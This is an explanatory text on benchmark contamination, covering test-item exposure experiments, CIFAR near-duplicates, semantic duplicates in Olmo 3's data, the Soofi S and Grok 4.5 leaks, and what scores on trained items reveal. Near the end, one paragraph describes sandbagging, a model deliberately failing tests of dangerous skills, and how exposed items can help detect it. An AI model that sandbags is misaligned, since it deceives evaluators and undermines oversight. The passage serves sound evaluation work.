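In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the multiple-choice experiment with a newer model of 1.5 billion parameters. To save computation, they ran it together with nine other experiments in a single training run of 210 billion tokens, and found no evidence that the experiments interfered with one another. The next table compares their results with some of the earlier ones. To make exposure comparable, it lists the number of times the model saw each question per billion training tokens.

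| Parameters | Training tokens | Times each question was seen | Times per billion tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 5 billion | 12 | 2.4 | 18 |
| 124 million | 37 billion | 12 | 0.3 | not detectable |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 4 | 0.13 | 16 |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 144 | 4.5 | 43 |
| 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 4 | 0.02 | about 1 |
| 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 144 | 0.7 | 19 |

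For a given model size, the gain is smaller when test items appear less often per billion tokens. But no number of copies is safe for every model. Test items that appeared 0.13 times per billion tokens raised the score of a model with 1.6 billion parameters by 16 points, while more than twice that frequency had no detectable effect on a model with 124 million.

The total dose also doesn't reflect when the model saw the questions. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted more questions only between multiples 1 and 2, as in the original forgetting experiment. After five more multiples of training, they could still detect an effect for questions the model had seen 144 times, whereas the much smaller model in the original experiment had lost its advantage. They also found a significant effect for questions seen four times but not for those seen 12 or 36 times, and they suspect this is because the groups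 of questions differed slightly to begin with. Such a difference could also explain part of the effect at 144 exposures, so the result is weak evidence that heavy exposure has a permanent effect, but it is a good reason not to assume complete forgetting.

The translation experiments support the role of capacity. When the training data contained test sentences paired with their translations, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose by up to 30 BLEU points, and the 1-billion-parameter model's by about 9. Even a single copy raised scores. On a clean test from the following year, the average improvement was up to 26 points smaller, so most of the gain did not come from better translation. Copies of only the original sentences or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects.

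Kocyigit and colleagues trained both models on 325 billion tokens, a Chinchilla multiple of about 16 for the smaller model but only 2 for the larger one. The larger model therefore had far less data per parameter, and we can't tell from this experiment how it would have scored at a multiple of 16.

A model also seems to need some existing ability in a language to benefit from repeated exposure to test items. The researchers inserted test translations from Wolof, Yoruba and Acehnese, languages they had left out of the rest of the training data, and BLEU stayed below 2 even with 100 copies. But more ability does not always mean a larger gain. Contamination helped more with translation out of English than into it, although the models were already better at translating into English.

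At the other extreme, *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes French and English models that include "Garlic" versions, trained heavily on the test sets of many benchmarks at the end of training. The 8-billion-parameter model matched the average score of Qwen-2-7B, a strong open model of similar size, only once test data made up 16% of the final training mix. Even at 75%, which meant hundreds of passes over the test data, its scores were not perfect. At higher shares, the model memorised the benchmarks so narrowly that a slight change in prompt format made its score collapse.

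Based only on the model's capacity and the training incentive, we would expect it to have memorised the test items more completely. Godey and colleagues think the rest of the training mix acted as regularisation. The late timing may also have limited memorisation, since updates are usually smaller at the end of training. The developers had also shuffled the answer options in some of the training copies, which may have had the same effect.

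The Garlic models also improved on some benchmarks that were not in the training mix. On CareQA, a test of healthcare knowledge, accuracy rose from 39.4% to 56.3% with 16% test data. Scores on three other benchmarks changed by no more than about two points. Training on many test sets can evidently teach a model something useful, perhaps including how to answer multiple-choice questions, so some of the gain on the exposed benchmarks may not be memorisation.

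### How weak the exposure has to be

A score on multiple-choice questions that a model saw in training can still be used as evidence of performance, with an error of perhaps one or two points, if the model saw each question only a few times and then trained on a lot of new text. In models trained on seven times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, seeing questions four times at random points added about one point. For OLMo-7B, most of the gain from four copies disappeared after 25,000 steps, or roughly 100 billion tokens. An error of one or two points hardly affects a claim that a model gets about 70% of such questions right, but it can undermine a claim that one model is a point better than another.

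Accidental exposure can be this weak. Godey and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data for HellaSwag items based on articles from the how-to website WikiHow. They found exact matches for 19% of these items. The matched items occurred a median of 12 times in a corpus of several trillion tokens, or about 0.003 times per billion tokens, the measure used in the table. OLMo-2-1B scored 4.3 points higher on the matched items than on WikiHow items in general. Most of the other models they tested also scored 2 to 3 points higher, so the matched items may be easier, or those models may have seen them too. If the matched items are easier, exposure explains only about two of OLMo-2-1B's 4.3 points.

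The same reassurance does not apply to test items in the final stage of training, because little new text follows them. The evidence is also weaker for tests with long answers. Ten copies hardly changed the scores in the MATH experiments, but those models were small, and a single copy raised the scores of much larger models in the translation experiments.

In both the multiple-choice and translation experiments, models with more parameters showed a larger effect when the training data stayed the same. A dose that distorts a small model's score will therefore probably distort a larger model's score as much or more if both train on the same text, at least until the score nears its maximum. A dose that has no effect on a small model may still affect a larger one unless the training data grows too. The threshold of around 100 copies for MATH may not apply to other models or tests.

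The most useful evidence about scale comes from Bordt and colleagues, who repeated their OLMo-7B experiment on the version with about 1.2 billion parameters. The two forgetting curves matched closely once they allowed the larger model 5.9 times as many tokens, the ratio of the models' sizes. The larger model forgot most of the contamination after about 15 tokens per parameter of further training. If the same ratio held, a model with 400 billion parameters would need about 6 trillion new tokens after the exposure. This is a long extrapolation from two models and four copies, but it suggests that evaluators should judge the amount of later training relative to the model's size. Leading developers often publish neither figure.

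The score a model would get without exposure also limits how much contamination can add. If a model would get 90% of the questions right, contamination can add at most 10 points. The small models in the MATH experiments could solve almost none of the problems, so they could gain nearly 100 points.

Most of these experiments used exact copies of the test items. Bordt and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained more than 20 points from training on reworded test questions. An evaluator who counts only exact copies may therefore greatly underestimate the model's exposure to the test.

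## Training data that lies close to every test item

A close neighbour is a training item so similar to a test item that it helps with the answer, such as a reworded test question. Coverage is dense when every item a model will be given has a close neighbour in its training data. A high score on the training items can then be good evidence of performance on new ones, provided that similar items have similar answers and real use stays inside the covered region.

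### What a close neighbour is worth

The one-nearest-neighbour classifier copies the answer of the most similar training item. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out how well it does with unlimited training data. Suppose there are two classes, and let r be the probability that an item has the less likely of its two possible labels. Even the best possible classifier gets such an item wrong with probability r. As training items accumulate, the nearest one comes so close that its own label is the less likely one with the same probability r. Copying it gives a wrong answer when exactly one of the two labels is the less likely one, which has probability

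2r(1 − r).

This is never more than 2r, so with enough data the nearest-neighbour classifier makes at most twice as many mistakes as the best possible classifier. If the best possible error is 5%, the nearest-neighbour error is at most 9.5%. If the labels involve no chance, r is 0 and, with enough data, copying the neighbour is always right. If the labels are coin flips, r is 0.5 and the error stays at 50% however dense the data are.

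A similar argument works for any model that predicts a number. Suppose the right answer changes by at most a for each unit of distance between two items, and the model's prediction changes by at most b. For a test item at distance d from a training item,

test error ≤ training error on the neighbour + (a + b)d,

because moving from one item to the other shifts the right answer by at most ad and the prediction by at most bd. With a = b = 1 and a neighbour at distance 0.05, the test error is at most 0.1 higher than the training error. This holds even if the model fits every training item exactly. It gives no useful guarantee for the lookup table, whose answer can jump to a guess as soon as an item differs at all from the stored one.

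### How quickly coverage runs out

Suppose each item consists of numbers between 0 and 1, and we want a training item in every cell of a grid with a spacing of 0.1. With two numbers per item, the grid has 100 cells, which a small dataset can fill. With ten numbers, it has ten billion cells, and a million training items would leave at least 99.99% of them empty. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, so its grid would have 10^3072 cells.

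Real images don't spread evenly over all these cells, since most combinations of pixels are noise. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) describes the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural data tend to lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If so, the training data only need to cover this surface. Researchers who dispute whether neural networks interpolate also disagree about how many dimensions the surface has and whether a trained network uses it.

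### Do neural networks interpolate?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a prediction as interpolation only if the new item lies inside the convex hull of the training items. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions.

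Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. In one test, they described each CIFAR image by a random selection of the 512 features from a network trained on ImageNet. With 10 features, 92% of the test images were inside the hull of the training images. This fell to 21% with 20 features and 0% with 30. Since such networks classify new images very well, the researchers conclude that lying outside the hull is not a sign of poor performance.

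A test item can lie outside the convex hull of the training data and still be very close to a training point, so being outside the hull doesn't rule out dense coverage. Suppose 1,000 training points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Their hull is a polygon with 1,000 sides. Nearly every new point on the circle is slightly outside it, but none is more than about 0.003 from a training point.

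Bonnasse-Gahot replied directly in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), examining the 128-unit last hidden layer of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A second network compressed the layer's activity into a few numbers and then reconstructed it. Eight numbers, and sometimes only four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. The vast majority of test images were inside the hull in this compressed space.

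When 16 numbers described each image, only about half of the test images were inside the hull of the training images, so the two criteria could be compared. Distance to the nearest training image predicted whether the network would classify a test image correctly, and knowing whether the image was inside the hull added little reliable information. The main exception was a group of networks that did badly on CIFAR-10 anyway. However, the distances were measured in the layer just before the network's decision, where images that the network confidently assigns to the same class will already be close together. The distances may therefore partly measure the network's confidence instead of the original similarity of the images.

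Other work disputes that a suitable low-dimensional space exists. *Deep Learning Generalization, Extrapolation, and Over-parameterization* (2022) reports finding no such space inside a trained residual network, and *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that classifying images requires significant extrapolation even with 64 features. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) adds that the distance to the hull is more than a technicality of high dimensions, because moving a test image to the hull changes it considerably, including the objects in it. Balestriero and colleagues also warn that compression can mislead. They applied eight popular compression methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the hull of the others, but the resulting two-dimensional pictures suggested interpolation.

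Much of this dispute is about which space to use and what to call the result. To interpret a score, we need to know how accuracy changes with distance from the training data, which we can measure without settling whether the model interpolates.

### Near-duplicates in CIFAR

The simplest case is a test image with an almost identical copy in the training set. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) searched for such copies in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 10,000 test images. They trained a small network, used its features to find the nearest training image for each test image, and had a person inspect the pairs, starting with the closest. Most duplicates were the same camera shot processed differently, such as with a shift in colour or position. Others were different photographs that looked almost the same.

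"Do We Train on Test Data? Purging CIFAR of Near-Duplicates" reports that 286 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100 have a duplicate in the training set. A residual network's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 0% on the duplicates and 5.3% on the whole test set. On CIFAR-100 it was 2.9% on the duplicates and 26.1% on the whole test set.

Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates, including a few pairs within the test set, with new images from the same source. Across six networks, the error rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The ranking changed only on CIFAR-10, where two networks with original errors of 3.89% and 3.90% swapped places.

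Not all of this rise comes from the loss of the duplicates. Their figures for the residual network allow a rough check:

| Test set | Original error | Error without the duplicates | Error with replacement images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.26% | about 5.4% | 5.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.05% | about 28.3% | 29.24% |

On CIFAR-10, leaving out the duplicates accounts for less than a third of the rise. The network must have got at least 16% of the replacement images wrong, so they were probably harder than ordinary test images. On CIFAR-100, where duplicates are more common, leaving them out accounts for most of the rise.

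*Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) reports that many duplicates remain in the cleaned CIFAR-10 test set, perhaps because Barz and Denzler's search checked only the single nearest neighbour. They mention another group's estimate of 8% for CIFAR-10, more than twice their own. For Fashion-MNIST, *Training on test data* (2019) describes removing 5.98% of the test images as too similar to training images, without replacing them. This lowered the accuracy of two simple classifiers from 82.9% to 82.0% and from 75.9% to 75.4%.

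Even a perfect score on near-duplicates changes the overall score only slightly when they make up a few per cent of the test. But if every test item has a close neighbour in the training data, the score contains no information about performance on items further away.

### When the score carries over to real use

Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly when they are close to its training data and 55% when they are not. If a share p of the questions it receives in real use are close, its overall accuracy is

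95p + 55(1 − p) per cent.

If nine in ten requests from one group of users are close to the training data, the model's accuracy for that group is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91%. If only two in ten are close for another group, it is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 55% = 63%. The same model would score 95% on a benchmark whose items are all close to the training data. That score is a good estimate for the first group and a very bad one for the second.

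The ranking of two models can also depend on what users ask. A second model that gets 90% of the close questions and 75% of the others right would score lower than the first on the benchmark, but it would do better in any use where fewer than 80% of the requests are close.

The score is therefore valid if real requests, like the test items, fall in the region the training data covers. An evaluator can check this by comparing a sample of real requests with the training data and measuring accuracy separately on the close and distant ones. For the distant requests, the evaluator needs fresh items, because training items can't be used to measure how accuracy falls with distance.

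The same applies to tests of behaviour. If a developer trains a model to act safely in invented scenarios and then tests it on similar ones, a pass shows that the model acts safely in scenarios of that kind. The pass is much weaker evidence of how the model will act in unfamiliar situations, where a failure may matter most.

One could object that a model trained on a broad enough range of tasks doesn't need to handle anything unfamiliar. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that some developers now aim to bring all common tasks within the training distribution, and that models may be useful even if their generalisation is mostly shallow. But they argue that evaluators should then openly give up the usual assumption that test items are separate from training items. They also doubt that even perfect interpolation would be equivalent in practice to handling new kinds of problems. The objection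 seems right for routine work, such as writing common short programs, but we can't tell from a benchmark score alone how much of a job is routine.

### Searching for semantic duplicates

A language model's training data can include semantic duplicates, items that are close to a test item because they teach what is needed to solve it, even though the wording differs. For example, one test item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, requires a function that flattens a nested list. Spiesberger and colleagues found training text containing a differently written function that does the same thing. They also count a more general problem as a semantic duplicate if its solution covers the test item.

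To find such duplicates, the researchers searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model converted each passage and each test item into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. For each test item, they took passages from the most similar 0.1% and asked another language model whether each was a semantic duplicate. They did this for MBPP and CodeForces, a set of harder problems from programming competitions.

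Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate among its 100 closest matches, and so did 75.9% of the CodeForces items. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The closest match was a duplicate for 28.4% of the CodeForces items.

Spiesberger and colleagues regard these shares as lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judging model missed some duplicates. In a check against 190 pairs labelled by hand, the model missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in one category of partial matches, but it also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. If an item counts as contaminated when any one of 100 pairs is accepted, a false-positive rate of 1% with independent mistakes would give 63% of items at least one false match.

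A stronger model therefore rechecked the pairs the first had accepted, and the CodeForces figure depends heavily on how well this second check worked. The MBPP result is much more reliable, because about 40% of the pairs drawn from the most similar 0.1% were duplicates, far more than a false-positive rate of 5.5% could produce.

Standard filters don't remove most of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the published filtering methods of several developers and applied them to the pairs they had found:

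| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's match on 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's match on 13 consecutive words or tokens | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full method | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full method | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These filters mostly look for shared strings of text, so they miss a solution that uses different names and a different structure. A developer can report that a corpus passed such a filter even though it contains a lesson for every test item.

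### Training on half a benchmark

Finding duplicates in training data doesn't show that they raise scores. The MuSR experiment described earlier was one of three in which Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of half a benchmark. Each time, they measured accuracy on the original items in both halves and on a control benchmark meant to test a related ability. The table lists their main results, in per cent.

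| Benchmark and training data | Half with duplicates in training | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, retold stories | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
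| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, other Python solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The MuSR result is the clearest case of shallow generalisation. Training on new stories built on the same logic raised the score as much as training on exact copies. Training on the most similar non-duplicate passages changed the score by less than three points, so similarity in topic alone does not explain the gain.

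The training answers were worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. Using a better teacher model led to larger gains, so some of the improvement on MuSR may come from learning how a better solver approaches this type of puzzle.

The evidence from the other two benchmarks is mixed. Paraphrases of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and a version that also changed the categories and the order of the clues lowered accuracy by almost nine points on both halves. Because of the leak described earlier, many of the supposedly unseen puzzles were not new to Olmo 3. On MBPP, exact duplicates mainly helped with the items the model had seen. Other Python solutions seemed to help with both halves, but each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the seven-point gain on the unseen half could be due to chance.

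The controls are also weak. The detective puzzles used as the control for MuSR were perhaps too hard to show an improvement. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, so a better logic puzzle solver might not do any better on it. HumanEval, the control for MBPP, is more suitable because it also consists of short programming problems, and its score rose by almost 12 points. In an earlier version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), the researchers guessed that the varied solutions had forced the model to generalise. So in the one case with a closely related control that the model could partly solve, training on semantic duplicates seems to have improved more than the benchmark score.

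Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic share of duplicates than fine-tuning on duplicates alone. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test item. They then trained three models on either 10,000 ordinary examples or the same set with 500 examples replaced by MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 items. After ten epochs, the models trained with duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items than those trained without them.

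For Olmo 3, part of this difference arose because the clean model's score fell, and after five epochs there was no difference. The dose is also less natural than it sounds, because the rate comes from simple programming tasks, which are common on the web, while the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. MuSR-style puzzles made up 5% of the training set, and each duplicated item had 40 exposures over ten epochs. The experiment shows that a small share of puzzles can raise the score on other puzzles of the same kind, but it is uncertain how large the effect is in ordinary training.

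### Why gains spread in one study and not in another

In the MATH contamination study described earlier, small models that had memorised the test solutions failed almost every reworded problem, but Olmo 3 improved on MuSR stories it had never seen in any form. Several differences between the two experiments could explain why their results differ.

Olmo 3 could already solve 66% of the MuSR mysteries, in which the model has to pick the guilty one of two suspects. The puzzles come from one generator, and a model can solve them by checking which suspect had the means, motive and opportunity. A model that learns to do this reliably from 125 stories can do it for the next 125. The MATH problems cover many topics and share no single procedure. The small models in that study also had almost no mathematical ability to build on. Memorizing the solutions word for word was probably the easiest way for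 them to reduce the training loss.

The form of the test matters as well, since choosing between two suspects is more forgiving than writing out a full solution.

The MBPP results suggest that model size is not the whole explanation. The same Olmo 3 model gained 17 points on problems it had seen as exact copies and only about two on the others. These programming problems are more varied than the murder mysteries, so learning the answer to one helps less with another. But the two studies differ in model, test and training method, so we can't tell how much each factor contributes.

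If a model scores about as well on unseen items of a benchmark as on the items it trained on, an evaluator can rule out memorisation as the main explanation, provided the unseen items have no duplicates in the training data. The model may still have generalised only shallowly, because a model that has learned only the benchmark's particular type of puzzle would also pass this check.

### The rephrased GPQA questions

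In July 2026 the developers of Soofi S, an open language model for German and English with about 32 billion parameters, disclosed that they had mistakenly trained it on rephrased test questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These included questions from GPQA Diamond, the benchmark's hardest subset. Their revised report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, explains how this happened.

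The developers had built a dataset called QA-base by rephrasing the training items of 25 standard benchmarks in English and German. GPQA has no training items. Its publishers released all the test questions as one file set, which the hosting website labels "train" by default. The software that assembled QA-base selected data by this label, so it included the test questions. People outside the project found them in the published dataset shortly after release. The developers confirmed this and then found the same mistake with three more benchmarks, none of which they had used to evaluate the model.

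QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data prepared for the late training stage in which it appeared. During that stage, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of 22 correct answers out of 198 questions. The developers followed the scores during training and saw nothing suspicious. The rise was gradual, and other benchmarks improved by similar amounts, with gains of 9.0 points on a set of science and mathematics questions and 18.3 on HumanEval.

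We can't tell how much of the 11-point gain came from the rephrased questions, because there was no comparison run without them. The late stage also contained better scientific text and worked reasoning, which could have raised the score on their own. The final 43.4% is therefore poor evidence that the model would do either well or badly on new questions of this kind.

The developers removed the GPQA scores from the report, recalculated the averages for all the models they had compared, and published a corrected dataset. They now check each source against a list of approved training files, which should prevent this mistake. They also plan to screen their final training data for runs of words shared with test items. This screening could miss many rephrased questions, judging by the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tested. A search for the English wording would also miss a German translation.

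The corrected QA-base still contains rephrased training items from the other benchmarks. This is deliberate, and the report points to similar data in the training of Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. These items are not contamination as long as the test questions are kept out of the training data, but they are close to the test items. The resulting scores are good evidence of performance on further questions in the style of those benchmarks, and weaker evidence of performance when the same knowledge is tested in a different form.

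## What exposed items still show about recall, failure and rank

If people will only ask a model questions it trained on, its score on those questions is the one that matters. Suppose a hotel trains a model to answer 300 fixed questions about its prices and opening hours, and guests choose from a menu of those questions. The model's training error is then its true error, as long as the hotel weights each question by how often guests choose it. A model that gets 291 of the 300 right has an unweighted score of 97%. But if guests choose the other nine questions a fifth of the time, only 80% of their questions will get a correct answer.

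Factual knowledge is similar. A model can't work out a minor politician's date of birth from general principles, so it can know the date only if its training data revealed it. Memorisation is therefore no objection to the claim that a model knows certain facts, because having learned them is the ability being claimed.

### Rare cases that a model has to memorise

Memorisation can also help with fresh items. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman considers data made up of many types of item, such as photographs of different birds from different angles. A few types are common and many others are rare. Knowing the label of one type doesn't help the learner label another, and the learner doesn't know in advance how common each type is.

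Suppose a type appears once among n training items. It may never appear again, or it may be one of many rare types that each recur occasionally, and a single example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. If frequencies have a long tail, such a type makes up roughly 1/n of the source on average, so a learner that doesn't store its label loses roughly 1/n in expected accuracy on fresh items. That loss is tiny, but a large training set can contain thousands of types that appear once.

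Types that appear exactly once in a sample together make up about 2N₂/n of the source, according to the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for rare species. Here n is the number of items in the sample and N₂ is the number of types that appear exactly twice. With 100,000 training items and 5,000 types that appear twice, this share is 10%, so a model that does not memorise the single examples could lose up to 10 points of accuracy on fresh items. If only 50 types appear twice, the loss is at most 0.1 points, because most of the types seen once are very rare in the source.

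So a good model may have to fit even its strangest training items. But fitting them doesn't show how many types are missing from the training set. By the same estimate, unseen types make up about N₁/n of the source, where N₁ is the number of types that appear once and n is the number of training items. If 10,000 types appear once among 100,000 items, about one fresh item in ten belongs to a type missing from the training set, even if the model's training score is 100%.

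### Facts that a model can give in only one form

A score on exposed facts is good evidence of recall in the form tested, but a model may recall a fact when asked one way and not when asked another. For example, the small models that memorised MATH solutions failed on reworded versions of the problems.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports when, during training, a language model could first give a fact in each of six formats. Once the model could give a fact in one format, the researchers checked whether it could also give it in another by the expected time. It could in 72.3% of cases when the second format was a multiple-choice question, but in only 49.7% when it was an open question and 31.9% when it was a sentence to complete. Passing a multiple-choice test is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model could produce the same facts without being given the options.

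The best-known failure of this kind is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" often failed to identify Bob's wife. This counts as a failure only if the reversed fact follows from the original, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. "Every spaniel is a dog", for example, doesn't imply that every dog is a spaniel.

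The main cause of this failure seems to be that most language models learn to predict text from left to right. *DiffER* (2026) summarises one explanation, in which parts of the network act as a one-way memory that retrieves Bob when given Alice but not Alice when given Bob. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which training on both orders made accuracy nearly the same in the two directions, and concludes that the models had understood what the inverse relation means and that word order was the obstacle.

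The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists the reversal curse as a representative failure. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on facts stated in one direction, and it answered almost none of the reversed questions correctly. When the fine-tuning data was prepared differently, it answered 50% correctly.

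Larger models can often get round the problem if they can reason before answering. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 language models on facts from Wikipedia and separated facts that a model had not stored from those it had stored but could not recall directly. When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not otherwise give. Reasoning helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. Before claiming that a model knows its training facts, an evaluator should therefore test them in each direction and format that users will need, and with the amount of reasoning that users will allow.

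### Why failure is harder to explain away

Memorisation can explain why a model without the relevant ability succeeds on a trained item, but not why a model fails. Suppose a capable model gets 80% of fresh items right and an incapable one gets 20%. Both then train on a set of such items, and each has probability m of memorising an item and so answering it correctly. The chance of failing an item is now 0.2(1 − m) for the capable model and 0.8(1 − m) for the incapable one.

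| Chance that an item sticks | Failure rate, capable model | Failure rate, incapable model | Likelihood ratio of a success, for ability | Likelihood ratio of a failure, for inability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 80% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 90% | 2% | 8% | 1.07 | 4 |

As a model memorizes more of its training items, a success on one of them becomes very weak evidence of ability. Failures become rarer, but each one is as informative as a failure on an item the model has not seen.

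A failure on a trained item can be more informative than a failure on an unseen one if capable models retain items more easily. In the experiments on repeated exposure, larger models did gain more from the same number of copies. If the capable model retains 90% of the items and the incapable one retains 50%, their failure rates are 2% and 40%. The incapable model is then 20 times as likely to fail on a trained item, compared with 4 times as likely on an unseen one.

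A low score on training items also sets a rough upper limit on accuracy on similar fresh items. As long as training on an item doesn't make a model worse at it, the model should do at least as well on the items it trained on, apart from chance variation. A model that gets only 30% of its training items right will probably get no more than about 30% of similar fresh ones right.

All this assumes that the failure reflects what the model can do. If the model has forgotten the item, as models often do after enough further training, the failure is no stronger evidence than a failure on a new item.

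When a test changes the answer format, a failure can be almost no evidence that the model lacks the fact. The model in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps, but at multiple-choice questions only after 99,000. It couldn't reliably judge whether a statement was true until much later in training. A multiple-choice test at 80,000 steps would have missed facts that the model could already give in a sentence.

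If a prompt requires an immediate answer, the model may fail to recall a fact that it would have found by reasoning first. Such a failure is good evidence of how well the model uses the fact without reasoning, but it does little to show that the model never learned it.

If an item has a **wrong label**, a model that "fails" it may have given the true answer despite training on the false one. RATT, a method that adds randomly labelled items to the training set, uses this principle. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 95%. A model that scores 98% must have matched some of the key's mistakes, and memorisation is a likely reason.

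Finally, a model may sandbag, meaning that it withholds effort and fails items it could answer. For example, it may have learned or been instructed to do badly on tests of dangerous skills. Items from its training data offer a partial check. If the model answers a question correctly in ordinary conversation but not in a formal test, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

### Ranking models with unequal preparation

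To rank two models by their scores on exposed items, we have to assume that exposure helped them equally. In July 2026 the AI company SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it trained with the coding-software company Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor has its own test of coding agents, CursorBench, which the research group Epoch AI describes as ambiguous tasks involving several files, taken from real Cursor sessions. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the company's own code, and acknowledged that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor left the score out of the announcement and removed the code from the data for future models.

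Cursor included Grok 4.5's score, with an asterisk, on the CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard. At high effort, Grok 4.5 scored 66.7%, tying for sixth with Anthropic's Opus 5 at high effort. The leading entry scored 70.5%. Cursor says the exact effect of the leaked code is unclear. Even a small effect would matter to the ranking. If the code raised all of Grok 4.5's scores by two points, its best entry belongs in tenth place, or in fourteenth if the increase was four points.

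Cursor later released CursorBench 4.0 with new, longer tasks, but Grok 4.5 is not on that leaderboard, so we can't compare its scores before and after. At high effort, the later Grok 4.6 scored 40.4%, compared with 44.7% for Opus 5. This gap would fit with the leak having helped Grok 4.5 match Opus 5, but it is weak evidence because both the model and the tasks had changed.

The score is probably too high for users outside Cursor. The advantage might be real for Cursor's own engineers, since a model that knows their code may be better at editing it.

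### Practice for the type of test

Models can also be unequally prepared for a test when none of its items have leaked. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call any use of knowledge about a test during training "training on the test task" (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*). For instance, a developer might add question-and-answer data to pretraining or choose the data mix that gives the best benchmark scores. They regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons misleading if some developers do more of it than others.

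They tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has mathematics word problems. None of the models had gone through the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The researchers divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, because developers began to report such practices at about that time. To compare models trained with the same amount of computation C, they fitted

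accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN,

where r is the accuracy of random guessing, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is then the average advantage of the newer models at equal computation. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task-related data for three epochs. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples from two other datasets. The advantage of the newer models shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

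They also recreated the advantage on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice data for one epoch, compared the copies with the originals, and then gave both groups further practice. The table shows each gap in percentage points.

| Comparison | Test | Gap before equal practice | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
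| Older models with and without practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models | ARC-Challenge as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models | HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

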